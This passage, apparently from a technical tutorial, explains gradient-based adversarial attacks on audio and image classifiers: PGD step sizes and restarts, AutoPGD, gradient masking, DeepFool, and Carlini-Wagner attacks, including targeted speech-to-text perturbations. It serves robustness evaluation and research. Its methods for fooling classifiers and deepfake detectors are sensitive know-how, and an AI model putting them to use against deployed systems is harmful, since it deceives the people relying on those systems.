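Each step must be short enough for the gradient to remain a good guide, but the total distance, α times the number of steps, must be long enough to reach the useful parts of the allowed region. Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255, changed each pixel by 1 per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 16, that gives 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the limit.

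A common choice now is α = ε/4. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) calls it standard practice for both BIM and PGD, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it with 20 steps. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses α = 2.5ε/K for K steps, which equals ε/4 when K is 10. The factor of 2.5 lets a sample cross its whole range, from −ε to ε, with room to spare. These conventions come largely from work on images, but Joshi and colleagues used a similar value, ε/5, for speech. A 2026 comparison of attacks on audio set α equal to ε, which risks the cycle described above.

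PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested PGD with ten steps on classifiers of computer-network data. A step size α of 0.01, which the paper had taken as the conventional choice, gave the weakest of five PGD attacks, and PGD overtook FGSM only when α reached 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move an input by at most 0.1, even if ε is larger. The paper recommends dividing ε by the number of steps, but then an input that changes direction, as b had to in the two-number example, cannot reach the limit.

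Published settings don't always make sense. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists an ε between 0.003 and 0.06 and a step size of 20 for PGD. A step that large would push every sample to one end of its allowed range, so 20 is probably the number of steps. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* uses a step of 1 with an L-infinity limit of 30, which takes at least 30 steps to reach from the original clip, and a step of 500 with an L2 limit of 6,400, which takes at least 13.

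*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) draws on AttackBench, a comparison of 102 attacks on nine image networks, and reports that different software implementations of the same attack can make a model appear much more or less robust.

### How much the extra steps gain

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image network, on 50,000 photographs. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but accuracy then barely changed until ε reached 32. BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM did at every ε below 48. A targeted version of BIM, which pushed each image toward the label with the lowest predicted probability, made the network mislabel most images even at a fairly small ε.

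Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, made a more recent comparison on a small network for handwritten digits, which labelled 98.63% of unattacked digits correctly:

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.0% | 93.9% | 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% | 9.5 |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% | 27.7 |
| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% | 21.9 |
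| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.3 |

PGD's extra steps help most at intermediate values of ε. When ε is small, PGD gains little over FGSM, probably because the first gradient is still accurate and few digits are close enough to a boundary to change label. It also gains little at ε = 0.30, where FGSM already fools nearly every digit. PGD was not run at full strength here, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.2.

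Networks trained to resist attacks give a better idea of how many steps are enough. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and it labelled 87.3% of unattacked photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing with only seven steps would have overstated the network's robustness by at least four percentage points.

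### Why start at random?

The two-number example has a second trap at (−1, 1), where the margin is 0.3. PGD reaches this corner if it starts at (−0.5, 0.5) and takes steps of 0.25. Both slopes there push it against the limits, so it stays and the attack fails. With many small steps, about 27% of random starting points lead to this corner, and the rest lead to (1, −1), where the attack succeeds. An attacker who tries five independent random starts and keeps the best result fails about 0.1% of the time.

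Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck at poor local maxima in real networks. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima of the loss, about as far apart as random points would be. But the final losses for each image were similar, with no extreme outliers. Some successful perturbations pointed away from the gradient at the original image, so FGSM's single step would have gone in the wrong direction.

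From these results they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks. Their strongest PGD attack on digits, with 100 steps and 20 starts, left 89.3% accuracy, and their 20-step attack on CIFAR-10 left 45.8%. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) later tested networks from the same work with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, which left 88.50% and 44.04% accuracy.

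For other defences, the conjecture doesn't hold for PGD as people used it. Croce and Hein tested 49 networks whose creators had reported robustness, many on the basis of PGD. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than reported for all but one, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

Extra random starts help measure one network's robustness but seem to matter less for ranking several networks. On the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained, going from one start to twenty lowered accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says that random restarts are especially useful against networks trained for robustness. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three starts raised attack success rates on ordinary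 image networks but left the comparison between architectures unchanged. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 networks with one start and with five, and the two rankings had a correlation above 0.97.

Restarts help only if the attacker combines their results clip by clip. Hummel and colleagues ran PGD five times with different random starts at ε = 0.15, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%. The overall figure is therefore stable, but the five runs could still have fooled partly different digits. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* instead counts an input as robust only if all three of its attacks fail on that input.

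Attacks on image classifiers now typically use around 10 to 20 steps and one to five starts. No comparable evidence shows that this is enough for audio, and Mehlman and colleagues used up to 100 steps on speech recognition. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls further.

### AutoPGD: letting the attack set its own step size

Croce and Hein argue that any fixed step size is a poor compromise, because large steps explore the allowed region but skip over good points, while small steps reach only nearby ones. Their AutoPGD attack starts with a step of 2ε, which is enough to move a sample across its whole allowed range, and halves the step when progress slows. The attacker chooses only the total number of steps.

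At certain checkpoints, the algorithm looks back over the steps since the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and later ones are closer together. AutoPGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

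After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found. It also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement in each update, which makes it less likely to bounce back and forth.

Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 image networks. On average, it reduced accuracy to 54.00%, only slightly lower than the 54.84% for the strongest fixed version, which used α = ε/4 and momentum.

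*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) disputes even this advantage, finding that AutoPGD often does no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes does worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under fixed-step PGD was usually within 1% of accuracy under the more computationally intensive combination of attacks used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. The paper proposes stopping a run early once it returns to an earlier point. This is safe when the classifier and the steps involve no randomness, because plain PGD would then repeat the same moves forever.

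AutoPGD is still used, for example in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). A well-chosen fixed step size works nearly as well, so AutoPGD's main benefit may be protecting testers from a badly chosen one.

### When the gradient disappears

No step size helps if the computed gradient is zero. This can happen when a classifier is very confident, and the cause is cross-entropy itself. With two classes, its gradient is

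∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇m

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and m is the margin. The first factor equals 1/(1 + eᵐ). At a margin of 1.5 it is 0.18, but at a margin of 20 it is about two billionths.

A tiny gradient wouldn't matter to an L-infinity attack in exact arithmetic, because the sign of a tiny number is still plus or minus one. But computers usually store these values with 32 bits. Once the margin passes about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1 and the correct class's term in the gradient becomes zero, so some signs may be wrong. When the margin is around 100, the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and the attack doesn't change the audio.

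A network can reach such margins without being more robust. The dog's bark from earlier has logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives 400, 250 and 50. The label stays the same for every clip, so the same perturbations fool the classifier, but the margin rises to 150 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

Croce and Hein tested PGD on a CIFAR-10 network from Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack had almost no effect until they divided the logits by a constant. On another network, from Pang and colleagues, AutoPGD reduced accuracy only to 89.48% with cross-entropy loss, but to less than 1% with a different loss.

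The simplest remedy is to attack the margin directly, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. The margin's gradient is ∇m, without the shrinking factor. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits cannot change the result. For the bark, this gives 1.5/3.5 = 0.43 both before and after multiplying the logits by 100. The ratio needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work against a detector that only separates real voices from fake ones, but the plain margin does.

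Across the 43 networks, changing the loss from cross-entropy to this ratio lowered AutoPGD's average from 54.00% to 48.53%, a far bigger improvement than the automatic step size gave. The margin did almost as well on average, at 49.46%, but was up to 21 percentage points worse on some networks. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a different loss, designed to reduce these rounding errors.

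### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

BIM, PGD and AutoPGD all need a limit ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If the margin were linear, the nearest point on the boundary would be at a distance of m/‖∇m‖₂, and the attacker could reach it in one step:

δ = −(m/‖∇m‖₂²) ∇m

A network's margin is not linear, so DeepFool takes this step, recomputes the margin and gradient there, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by about 2%, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary.

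In the two-number example, the first step goes to (0.96, 0.19), where the linear formula predicts a margin of zero but the actual margin is 0.28. The second step goes to (1.06, 0.02), where the margin is −0.02 and the label is wrong. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.06. The smallest perturbation that changes the label is about (0.69, −0.37), with a norm of 0.78, so DeepFool's is 35% longer than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their method doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

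With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class and moves toward the nearest boundary, which may not be the one for the class with the second-highest logit. In the bark example, dog's logit exceeds car horn's by 1.5 and siren's by 3.5. If the gradients of these gaps have lengths 5 and 20, respectively, the distances are 0.30 and 0.175, so siren is closer. Because DeepFool selects the class itself, it works only as an untargeted attack, a limitation noted in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

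DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps on the image networks of 2015. For one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for FGSM. That comparison favours DeepFool, because FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool 90% of them, and it changes every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient under an L2 norm. The gap narrowed from a factor of five to three with an L-infinity version of DeepFool. For audio, Alfonso Sallo and colleagues ran DeepFool on spectrograms and allowed it between 100 and 600 steps.

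### What the steps cost

Each gradient step takes one forward pass through the classifier and at least one backward pass. For K steps, R starts and C classes, the costs per clip are:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| BIM | K | K |
| PGD | K × R | K × R |
| AutoPGD, one start | K | K |
| DeepFool | K | K × C |

Checking whether the label has changed requires no extra computation during the run, because the next step's forward pass already computes the predicted label. Only the final point needs an additional forward pass.

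PGD with 20 steps and five starts needs 100 forward and 100 backward passes, and the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on digits needed 2,000 of each. Even that is fewer than the 16,000 extra runs needed to estimate a single gradient without the weights. The attacker can save work by running later starts only on the clips where earlier starts failed.

DeepFool takes few steps, but each one requires a lot of computation because it needs a separate gradient for every class. With 50 sound classes, each step takes 50 backward passes, although the attacker can reduce this by restricting the search to a handful of likely labels.

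## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find the smallest change?

DeepFool looks for the smallest harmful perturbation by treating the boundary between classes as straight. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same goal but is slower. It uses a general-purpose optimiser to minimise the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that applies until the classifier gives the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner released the attack in 2016 and presented it at a conference in 2017. They gave versions for several norms and recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it against the L2 version first.

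### Turning the label into a penalty

The targeted problem is to minimise the L2 norm of δ while making the classifier output the label t. A gradient method can't work with the label directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that reaches zero when the label becomes t:

f(x + δ) = max(highest other logit − z_t, −κ)

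Here z_t is the target's logit and κ (kappa) is a constant, zero in the basic version. The attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much the label matters compared with the size of the perturbation. Squaring the norm doesn't change which perturbation is smallest, and it gives the size term a simple gradient, 2δ.

The dog's bark from earlier has logits of 4.0 for dog, 2.5 for car horn and 0.5 for siren. If the target is siren, f starts at 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits to 2.0, 1.8 and 2.1. Siren's logit is now the highest by 0.1, so f is zero and only the size term still has a slope. The optimiser therefore shrinks the perturbation until siren's logit is barely the highest, close to the decision boundary.

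An untargeted attack uses the margin m:

f(x + δ) = max(m, −κ)

*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020), a study of sound classifiers, gives both forms. Joshi and colleagues write the untargeted one as max(m + κ, 0), which differs only by a constant and so has the same gradient. Carlini and Wagner didn't test untargeted attacks, which they regard as a faster but often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the closest result. Attacking every wrong class would take 49 runs for a classifier with 50 classes.

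Some speaker recognition systems have no correct class whose score an attack can lower. *AS2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a stranger who wants a smart home to accept them as any member of the family. None of the enrolled voices is the stranger's, so the attack needs a different loss.

### An example with a straight boundary

Suppose again that a clip has only two samples and the attacker adds a to one and b to the other. The margin is

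m = 5 − (3a + 4b)

in arbitrary units, with no limit on the range of the samples for now. With κ at zero, the untargeted attack is

minimise a² + b² + c · max(5 − 3a − 4b, 0)

While the margin is positive, the slopes of this total with respect to a and b are 2a − 3c and 2b − 4c. Both are zero at a = 1.5c and b = 2c, so the search stops there unless it reaches the boundary first.

With c = 0.2, the search stops at (0.3, 0.4), where the margin is still 2.5, so the attack fails. The total at this halfway point is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, which is lower than the total of 1 for either leaving the clip unchanged or going all the way to the boundary. With c = 0.4, the search reaches (0.6, 0.8), where the margin is zero. This perturbation has an L2 norm of 1, and no shorter one reaches the boundary. A larger c gives the same answer, because going further makes the perturbation longer without lowering f.

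The attacker doesn't know in advance that 0.4 is the critical value and finds it by binary search:

| Try | c | Search stops at | Margin | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | Lower c |
| 2 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | Lower c |
| 3 | 0.25 | (0.375, 0.5) | 1.875 | Raise c |
| 4 | 0.375 | (0.563, 0.75) | 0.313 | Raise c |
| 5 | 0.438 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | Lower c |

A margin of zero is strictly a tie, but in practice the optimiser repeatedly crosses the decision boundary, and the attacker keeps the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

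FGSM would change both samples by ε, which lowers the margin to 5 − 7ε, so it needs an ε of at least 5/7, or about 0.714. Its L2 norm is then 1.01, slightly more than the Carlini-Wagner result, but its largest change is 0.714 instead of 0.8. Each perturbation is the smallest possible under the norm its attack uses. The L2 norms are close here because the two slopes are similar. If only 160 of a clip's 16,000 samples had much effect on the margin, and all 160 had equal slopes, the sign perturbation would have ten times the L2 norm of the smallest one, making it 20 dB louder.

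### Choosing c for a real network

In the example, any c above 0.4 works equally well, but with a real network, too large a c leads to a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on handwritten digits. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. They explain that a large c makes the first steps greedy. The optimiser lowers f as fast as possible without regard to the perturbation's size, and can end up at a point on a curved boundary that is farther from the original input than necessary.

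Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c that changes the label. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest they could get with any c, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

This search takes many gradient steps. In their comparison of design choices, Carlini and Wagner allowed 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. PGD with 20 steps and five starts takes 100. Most of the extra steps were a precaution, because 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the optimum, and none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image. Software often lets the user shorten the search. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, fixing c and skipping the binary search makes the attack faster.

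Joshi and colleagues kept the search over c but allowed only ten gradient steps for each c and five changes of c, with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam, the optimiser that Carlini and Wagner chose, usually takes steps about as long as its learning rate. If Joshi and colleagues' optimiser does the same, ten steps can change a sample by only about 0.01. An attack that stops so early may miss perturbations much smaller than the one it finds.

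Papers also differ in which term the constant multiplies. Chen and colleagues put it in front of the size term, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, so raising it makes the perturbation quieter instead of louder. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* calls c the "confidence" and lists values of 0, 10, 25, 35 and 50, with κ fixed at zero. Setting c to 0 would leave every clip unchanged, so these are probably values of κ.

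### Why use logits instead of probabilities?

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on MNIST digits with randomly chosen targets:

| What f measures | Success rate | Mean L2 norm of successful perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 44% | 3.47 |
| 0.5 minus the target's probability, cut off at zero | 55% | 4.03 |
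| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner chose a penalty that adds κ to the gap between logits and cuts the result off at zero. The three penalties that use probabilities without a logarithm failed about half the time, because softmax flattens probabilities near 0 and 1. Suppose there are two classes and the target's logit is 15 below the other. The target's probability is about 0.0000003, and its slope with respect to the gap is just as small, so c must be in the millions before the optimiser moves. By the time the gap has closed, the slope is 0.25, about 800,000 times steeper, and the same c outweighs the size of the change so heavily that size has almost no effect.

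Their measurements fit this explanation. For the penalty based on 0.5 minus the target's probability, the average c was about a million. Along a straight line from an original image to its altered version, the target's logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The slope of a logit gap therefore stays fairly steady, so one value of c can work for the whole path.

Carlini and Wagner give the same reason for the long perturbations under cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there. In a targeted attack, −log p_t is steepest when the target's probability p_t is near zero, so it should start the optimiser moving about as well as the logit gap does. A more likely problem is that cross-entropy has no cut-off, so the loss keeps falling as p_t rises, even after the label has changed. In the two-sample example, cross-entropy would give the shortest perturbation only at c = 0.8,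 and a longer one for every larger c.

### What κ does

If a perturbation barely changes the label, almost any further change to the clip could change it back. Setting κ above zero makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds the next highest logit by κ. In the two-sample example, κ = 5 requires a margin of −5. The shortest perturbation is then (1.2, 1.6), twice as long as before and so 6 dB louder.

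Carlini and Wagner used κ to make perturbations transfer, meaning that they also fool networks other than the one they were computed on. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and raised κ from 0 to 40. The share of perturbations that transferred rose steadily, then levelled off near 100% at a κ of about 20. The same κ can have a different effect on other networks because it is measured in logits. If a network's logits were 100 times as large, a lead of 20 would be trivial.

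How far the attack goes past the boundary also affects measures based on scores instead of labels. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* reports the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake and a random real voice in the right order. For detectors that read raw audio, the AUC averaged 0.51 under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 0.09 under PGD. PGD looks stronger on this measure, and one possible reason is that it runs for a fixed number of steps and can push the scores far into the wrong class, while the Carlini-Wagner attack with a low κ stops near the threshold. The two attacks could therefore change a similar number of labels and still give very different AUCs.

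### Keeping the recording valid

PGD keeps x + δ between −1 and 1 by clipping it after each step. This can work poorly with an optimiser that uses its earlier steps to choose the next one, because clipping changes the audio between steps. If the audio is clipped only inside f, the slope of f is zero for any sample beyond the limit, so the gradient of f doesn't push that sample back into range.

Carlini and Wagner avoided both problems by changing the variable. For audio, their substitution becomes

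x + δ = tanh(w)

The optimiser can set w to any number, because tanh always returns a value between −1 and 1. The search starts at w = arctanh(x), which gives back the original clip. A sample at exactly 1 or −1 would need an infinite w, so the attacker scales the range very slightly.

For most audio, the substitution makes little difference. The slope of tanh(w) is 1 − (x + δ)², which is 0.99 for a sample at 0.1, so w behaves almost like the sample. For a sample at 0.99, the slope is only 0.02, so the optimiser can barely move the sample. On digits, clipping after each step did as well as the substitution, with a mean L2 norm of 3.41 compared with 3.47 for the substitution. Clipping inside f gave a mean norm of 4.11.

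The original formula is ½(tanh(w) + 1) because image pixels run from 0 to 1, so it has to be adapted for sound. *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* writes the altered input as ½[tanh(arctanh(x) + δ) + 1]. With δ = 0, this gives (x + 1)/2 instead of x, so applying it to a waveform would turn silence into a constant 0.5 before the attack began.

The attack uses Adam, a standard optimiser for training networks. Adam keeps running averages of each sample's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to scale that sample's steps. Carlini and Wagner found that plain gradient descent, with or without momentum, gave equally good perturbations but took much longer. To avoid poor local minima, they also suggest starting from several random points, each no farther from the original input than the closest adversarial example found so far.

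The result lies so close to the boundary that rounding its pixel values to whole numbers for an image file can undo the attack. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner adjusted one pixel at a time until the label changed again, and this repair never failed. Rounding to 16-bit audio samples can also undo the attack, but the steps are much finer.

### The L-infinity version

Replacing ‖δ‖₂² with the L-infinity norm doesn't work well, because that norm depends only on the largest change. If one sample has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the optimiser reduces the first, but the norm doesn't penalise small increases in the second. On the next step the second may be larger, and the optimiser can alternate between the two indefinitely.

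Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change that exceeds a threshold τ (tau):

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

Carlini and Wagner print δᵢ without the absolute value, but a large negative change clearly has to count too. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the search succeeds with every change below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. Otherwise the search ends. Reducing τ from 1 to 0.001, a realistic limit for audio, takes 66 reductions. To choose c, the attacker starts with a very small value and doubles it after each failure.

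The L∞ version improved much less on earlier attacks than the L2 version did. With random targets on CIFAR-10, its perturbations averaged 0.013, against 0.014 for an iterative sign attack like BIM. With the easiest target for each image, the iterative attack's perturbations averaged 0.0078 and the L∞ version's averaged 0.0092, even though Carlini and Wagner describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones. The L2 version found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with a mean L2 norm of 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet.

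### How defensive distillation failed

Carlini and Wagner designed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence from Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It relies on a version of softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before computing the probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender takes four steps:

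1. Train a network, the teacher, with softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training data and record its probabilities, for example 80% dog and 18% car horn, instead of just "dog".
3. Train a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities, again at temperature 100.
4. Use the second network at temperature 1.

The softer labels inflated the network's logits, although they were meant to remove its blind spots by preventing overfitting. To give dog, car horn and siren probabilities of 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02 at temperature 100, a network needs logits such as 400, 250 and 50, a hundred times those of the original bark. At temperature 1, logits that large make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, so an attack that depends on it makes no progress.

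Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, confirmed this on MNIST. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. They then modified the attack that had failed, which changes a few pixels at a time, by dividing the logits by T before the softmax and simplifying how the attack picks pixels. On the distilled network, the modified attack reached its target for 96.4% of digits and changed about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to fool.

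The 2017 attack works without the division. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies f by 100, and the binary search compensates with a c 100 times smaller. In the two-sample example, the critical value would fall from 0.4 to 0.004 and the perturbation would stay the same. The attack succeeded on every image against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, under every norm that Carlini and Wagner tried. They found almost no correlation between temperature and perturbation size on MNIST for temperatures from 1 to 100.

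Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This slightly overstates the result for CIFAR-10, where the mean L2 norm of the perturbations with random targets rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals. Perturbations computed on an ordinary network also transferred to a distilled one, and all of them did once κ reached 40. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM kept failing against distilled networks even with the logits divided by T.

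Distillation became a standard example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack although small harmful perturbations still exist.

### The 2018 attack on speech-to-text

The Carlini-Wagner speech attack makes a speech-to-text system transcribe audio as a phrase the attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner tested it on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which divides each second of audio into 50 frames and gives every frame a probability for each letter, for a space and for a blank. To get a phrase from these frames, the system merges repeated characters and then removes the blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t" and "c, blank, a, t, t" both become "cat".

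The margin doesn't apply directly, because the output is a phrase and a phrase has no logit of its own. The attack instead uses the loss that speech researchers use for training, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the frame sequences that reduce to the chosen phrase. The attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC(x + δ, phrase)

subject to a limit τ on the loudest sample of the perturbation. Each time the attack succeeds, the attacker lowers the limit and continues, until it can no longer produce the phrase.

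Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong target phrases for each of 100 recordings. The attack produced the exact phrase every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. The middle 95% of distortions ranged from −15 to −45 dB. One perturbation took about an hour on a graphics card of the time, or a few minutes each when they computed ten at once.

This distortion figure compares the perturbation's loudest sample with the clip's loudest sample, so it is not an SNR with the sign reversed. At −31 dB, the perturbation peaks at 2.8% of the clip's peak. If a clip has a peak of 1 and an RMS level of 0.1, and the perturbation stays at ±0.028 throughout, the SNR is only 11 dB. The SNR is usually higher, but the peak figure alone isn't enough to calculate it.

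CTC loss has the same weakness as cross-entropy. If the system transcribes "oven" and the attacker wants "open", making the o more certain still lowers the loss, although only the v needs to change. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a second stage, which uses the result of the first to fix the character each frame should produce. It then applies a gap penalty to each frame, so frames that are already right add nothing to the loss. Their printed formula has the sign reversed and would penalise frames that are right. Each frame also gets its own c, because some characters are harder to produce than others. The second stage lowered the mean distortion to −38 dB. The resulting audio works reliably only when the system picks the most likely character in each frame, and often fails against the more thorough search that many systems use.

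### Which attack did a paper run?

Audio researchers call both attacks "C&W", along with several hybrids. The loss and the way the attack limits the perturbation are the best clues:

| Loss | What limits the perturbation | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between logits | Size penalty, with a search for c | The 2017 attack | Joshi and colleagues |
| Gap between logits | Fixed ε, with projection | PGD with a different loss | *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) |
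| Transcription loss | Size penalty and a peak limit | The speech attack | Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* |
| Cross-entropy | Size penalty and a fixed ε | The speech attack adapted to a classifier | Prinz and Flexer |

The PGD hybrid is called CW∞, so it is easy to confuse with the original L-infinity version, which uses a shrinking threshold. Pizarro and colleagues, who work on speech recognition, use the speech attack, but their formula has a fixed limit instead of a shrinking one.

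The adapted version is the most misleading, because it attacks a classifier but isn't the attack Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. Prinz and Flexer replaced CTC loss with cross-entropy, moved each sample according to the sign of the gradient, clipped the perturbation to ±ε, and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. This is close to targeted BIM. Because each update uses only the gradient's sign, the size penalty changes a sample's update only when the penalty's gradient outweighs the cross-entropy gradient at that sample.

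Praher, Prinz and colleagues (2021), in *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification*, ran the same version on a network that detects singing, to check whether a popular method for explaining a network's decisions identifies the parts of a sound that caused them. With ε = 0.01 and up to 1,000 steps, the attack changed the label of 60.5% of the excerpts when applied to the waveform. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% for both of their attacks, but the lower rate doesn't show that the singing detector is robust. This version has a fixed limit and a fixed weight for the loss, so it fails on clips where the original attacks would allow a louder perturbation.

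### Why a success rate needs a distortion figure

An attack with no limit on the size of its changes will almost always reach a 100% success rate. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful "no matter how much change was required", so their 100% is mainly evidence that the optimiser didn't get stuck. That was enough to refute a defence that had seemed to stop attacks altogether, but for comparing ordinary classifiers, the size of the perturbation is the result that matters.

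On audio, C&W can find much smaller changes than FGSM. In a comparison by Prinz and Flexer, FGSM and their version of C&W each fooled the classifier on about 153 of 200 clips, but the average SNR was −8 dB for FGSM and 44 dB for C&W.

A distortion figure can mislead without a success rate, because papers usually average distortion over successful attacks only. When Carlini and Wagner tried the hardest target for each digit, the penalty based on the gap between probabilities produced changes with a mean L2 norm of 2.93, compared with 6.03 for the penalty based on the gap between logits. But the probability penalty succeeded on only 18% of digits, presumably the easiest ones, while the logit penalty succeeded on all of them.

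*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) argues for showing accuracy at every perturbation limit instead of at one. It also keeps the smallest successful perturbation from each run, since many implementations return the last one, which may be worse. One run of a smallest-perturbation attack is enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation limit. Suppose the quietest successful perturbations for five clips have SNRs of 50, 45, 40, 25 and 5 dB. The success rate is 100% with no limit, but the attack succeeds on only three clips if the SNR must be at least 30 dB, and on only one if it must be at least 48 dB.

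## Is the waveform attacked, or the spectrogram?

All of these attacks need a gradient, which the attacker can compute with respect to either the audio samples or the spectrogram. Changing the samples directly gives a recording that anyone can play or upload. An attacker who changes the spectrogram instead can treat it as an image and reuse image software unchanged, as many audio papers do, but still has to find a sound that produces the altered spectrogram.

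### How a gradient gets through the front end

Every step of the log-mel front end has a slope that back-propagation can use. One cell of the spectrogram covers one window of audio and one mel band, and its value comes from these steps:

| Step | What it computes | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Window | uₙ = hₙxₙ | hₙ |
| Fourier transform | Rₖ = Σₙ uₙ cos(ωₖn), Iₖ = −Σₙ uₙ sin(ωₖn) | cos(ωₖn) and −sin(ωₖn) |
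| Power | Pₖ = Rₖ² + Iₖ² | 2Rₖ and 2Iₖ |
| Mel filter | M = Σₖ aₖPₖ | aₖ |
| Logarithm | S = log(M + η) | 1/(M + η) |
| Normalisation | F = (S − μ)/σ | 1/σ |

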